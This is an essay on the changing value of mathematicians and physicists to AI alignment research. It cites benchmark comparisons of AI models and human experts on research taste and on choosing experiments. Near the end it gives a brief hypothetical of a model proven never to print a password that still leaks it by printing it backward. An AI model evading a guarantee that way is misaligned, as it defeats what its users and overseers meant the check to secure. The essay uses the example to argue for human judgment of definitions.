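AI models now prove major theorems, so alignment researchers may have less need for a Fields medalist to answer a precisely stated mathematical question.

Models have also become good at choosing experiments once they have a problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, so where the expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a given score, it would typically need

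*40 / 2.3 ≈ 17 hours*

The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model was also cheaper, averaging $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for the experts.

This lead will probably grow while a recruit is learning. Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Over 18 months, that rate would multiply it by

*2⁶ = 64*

The quality of the models' final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, but at that rate it would still more than double in 18 months. An employer would therefore gain little by training a physicist to tune experiments on problems that someone else has defined.

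TasteVal did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving, and its tasks had a clear score, which real alignment problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment to see how much results varied by chance, whereas the strongest human experts measured that variation first and ignored improvements smaller than it.

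None of the 540 submissions from 18 models had an important component that was missing from the published literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models and the experts both mostly combined existing methods, so this comparison doesn't show that people are still far more original.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested something closer to problem choice. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate system then tried to run all 415 proposals. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but the proposals that the models ranked highest were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first. There was therefore little evidence that the models could tell which ideas to pursue, though human specialists might have judged the experiments differently from the AI auditors.

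Mathematicians and physicists who move into alignment may be more valuable for posing problems and judging answers than for solving problems. Suppose an AI proves that a model will never print a certain password. The theorem may be correct, but the model could still reveal the password by printing it backward. Someone has to notice that the theorem doesn't guarantee what the user wanted. Mathematicians have a lot of practice at turning vague ideas into definitions and finding cases where those definitions fail.

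But people also need to know a field well to choose its problems, and this knowledge transfers poorly between fields. AI is taking over much of the work that eminent mathematicians could do with the least retraining. The remaining work includes judging whether a definition of honesty or obedience captures what matters in a real AI system, which a newcomer can't do without learning enough about such systems. AI assistants could therefore cut the time to a first useful paper to six months or less, but do little to shorten the two to three years a newcomer needs before working independently.

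Some recruits may also dislike the new role. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. If AI does most of the solving, he may spend more time choosing problems and checking answers, which is closer to managing a project than to solving problems himself.
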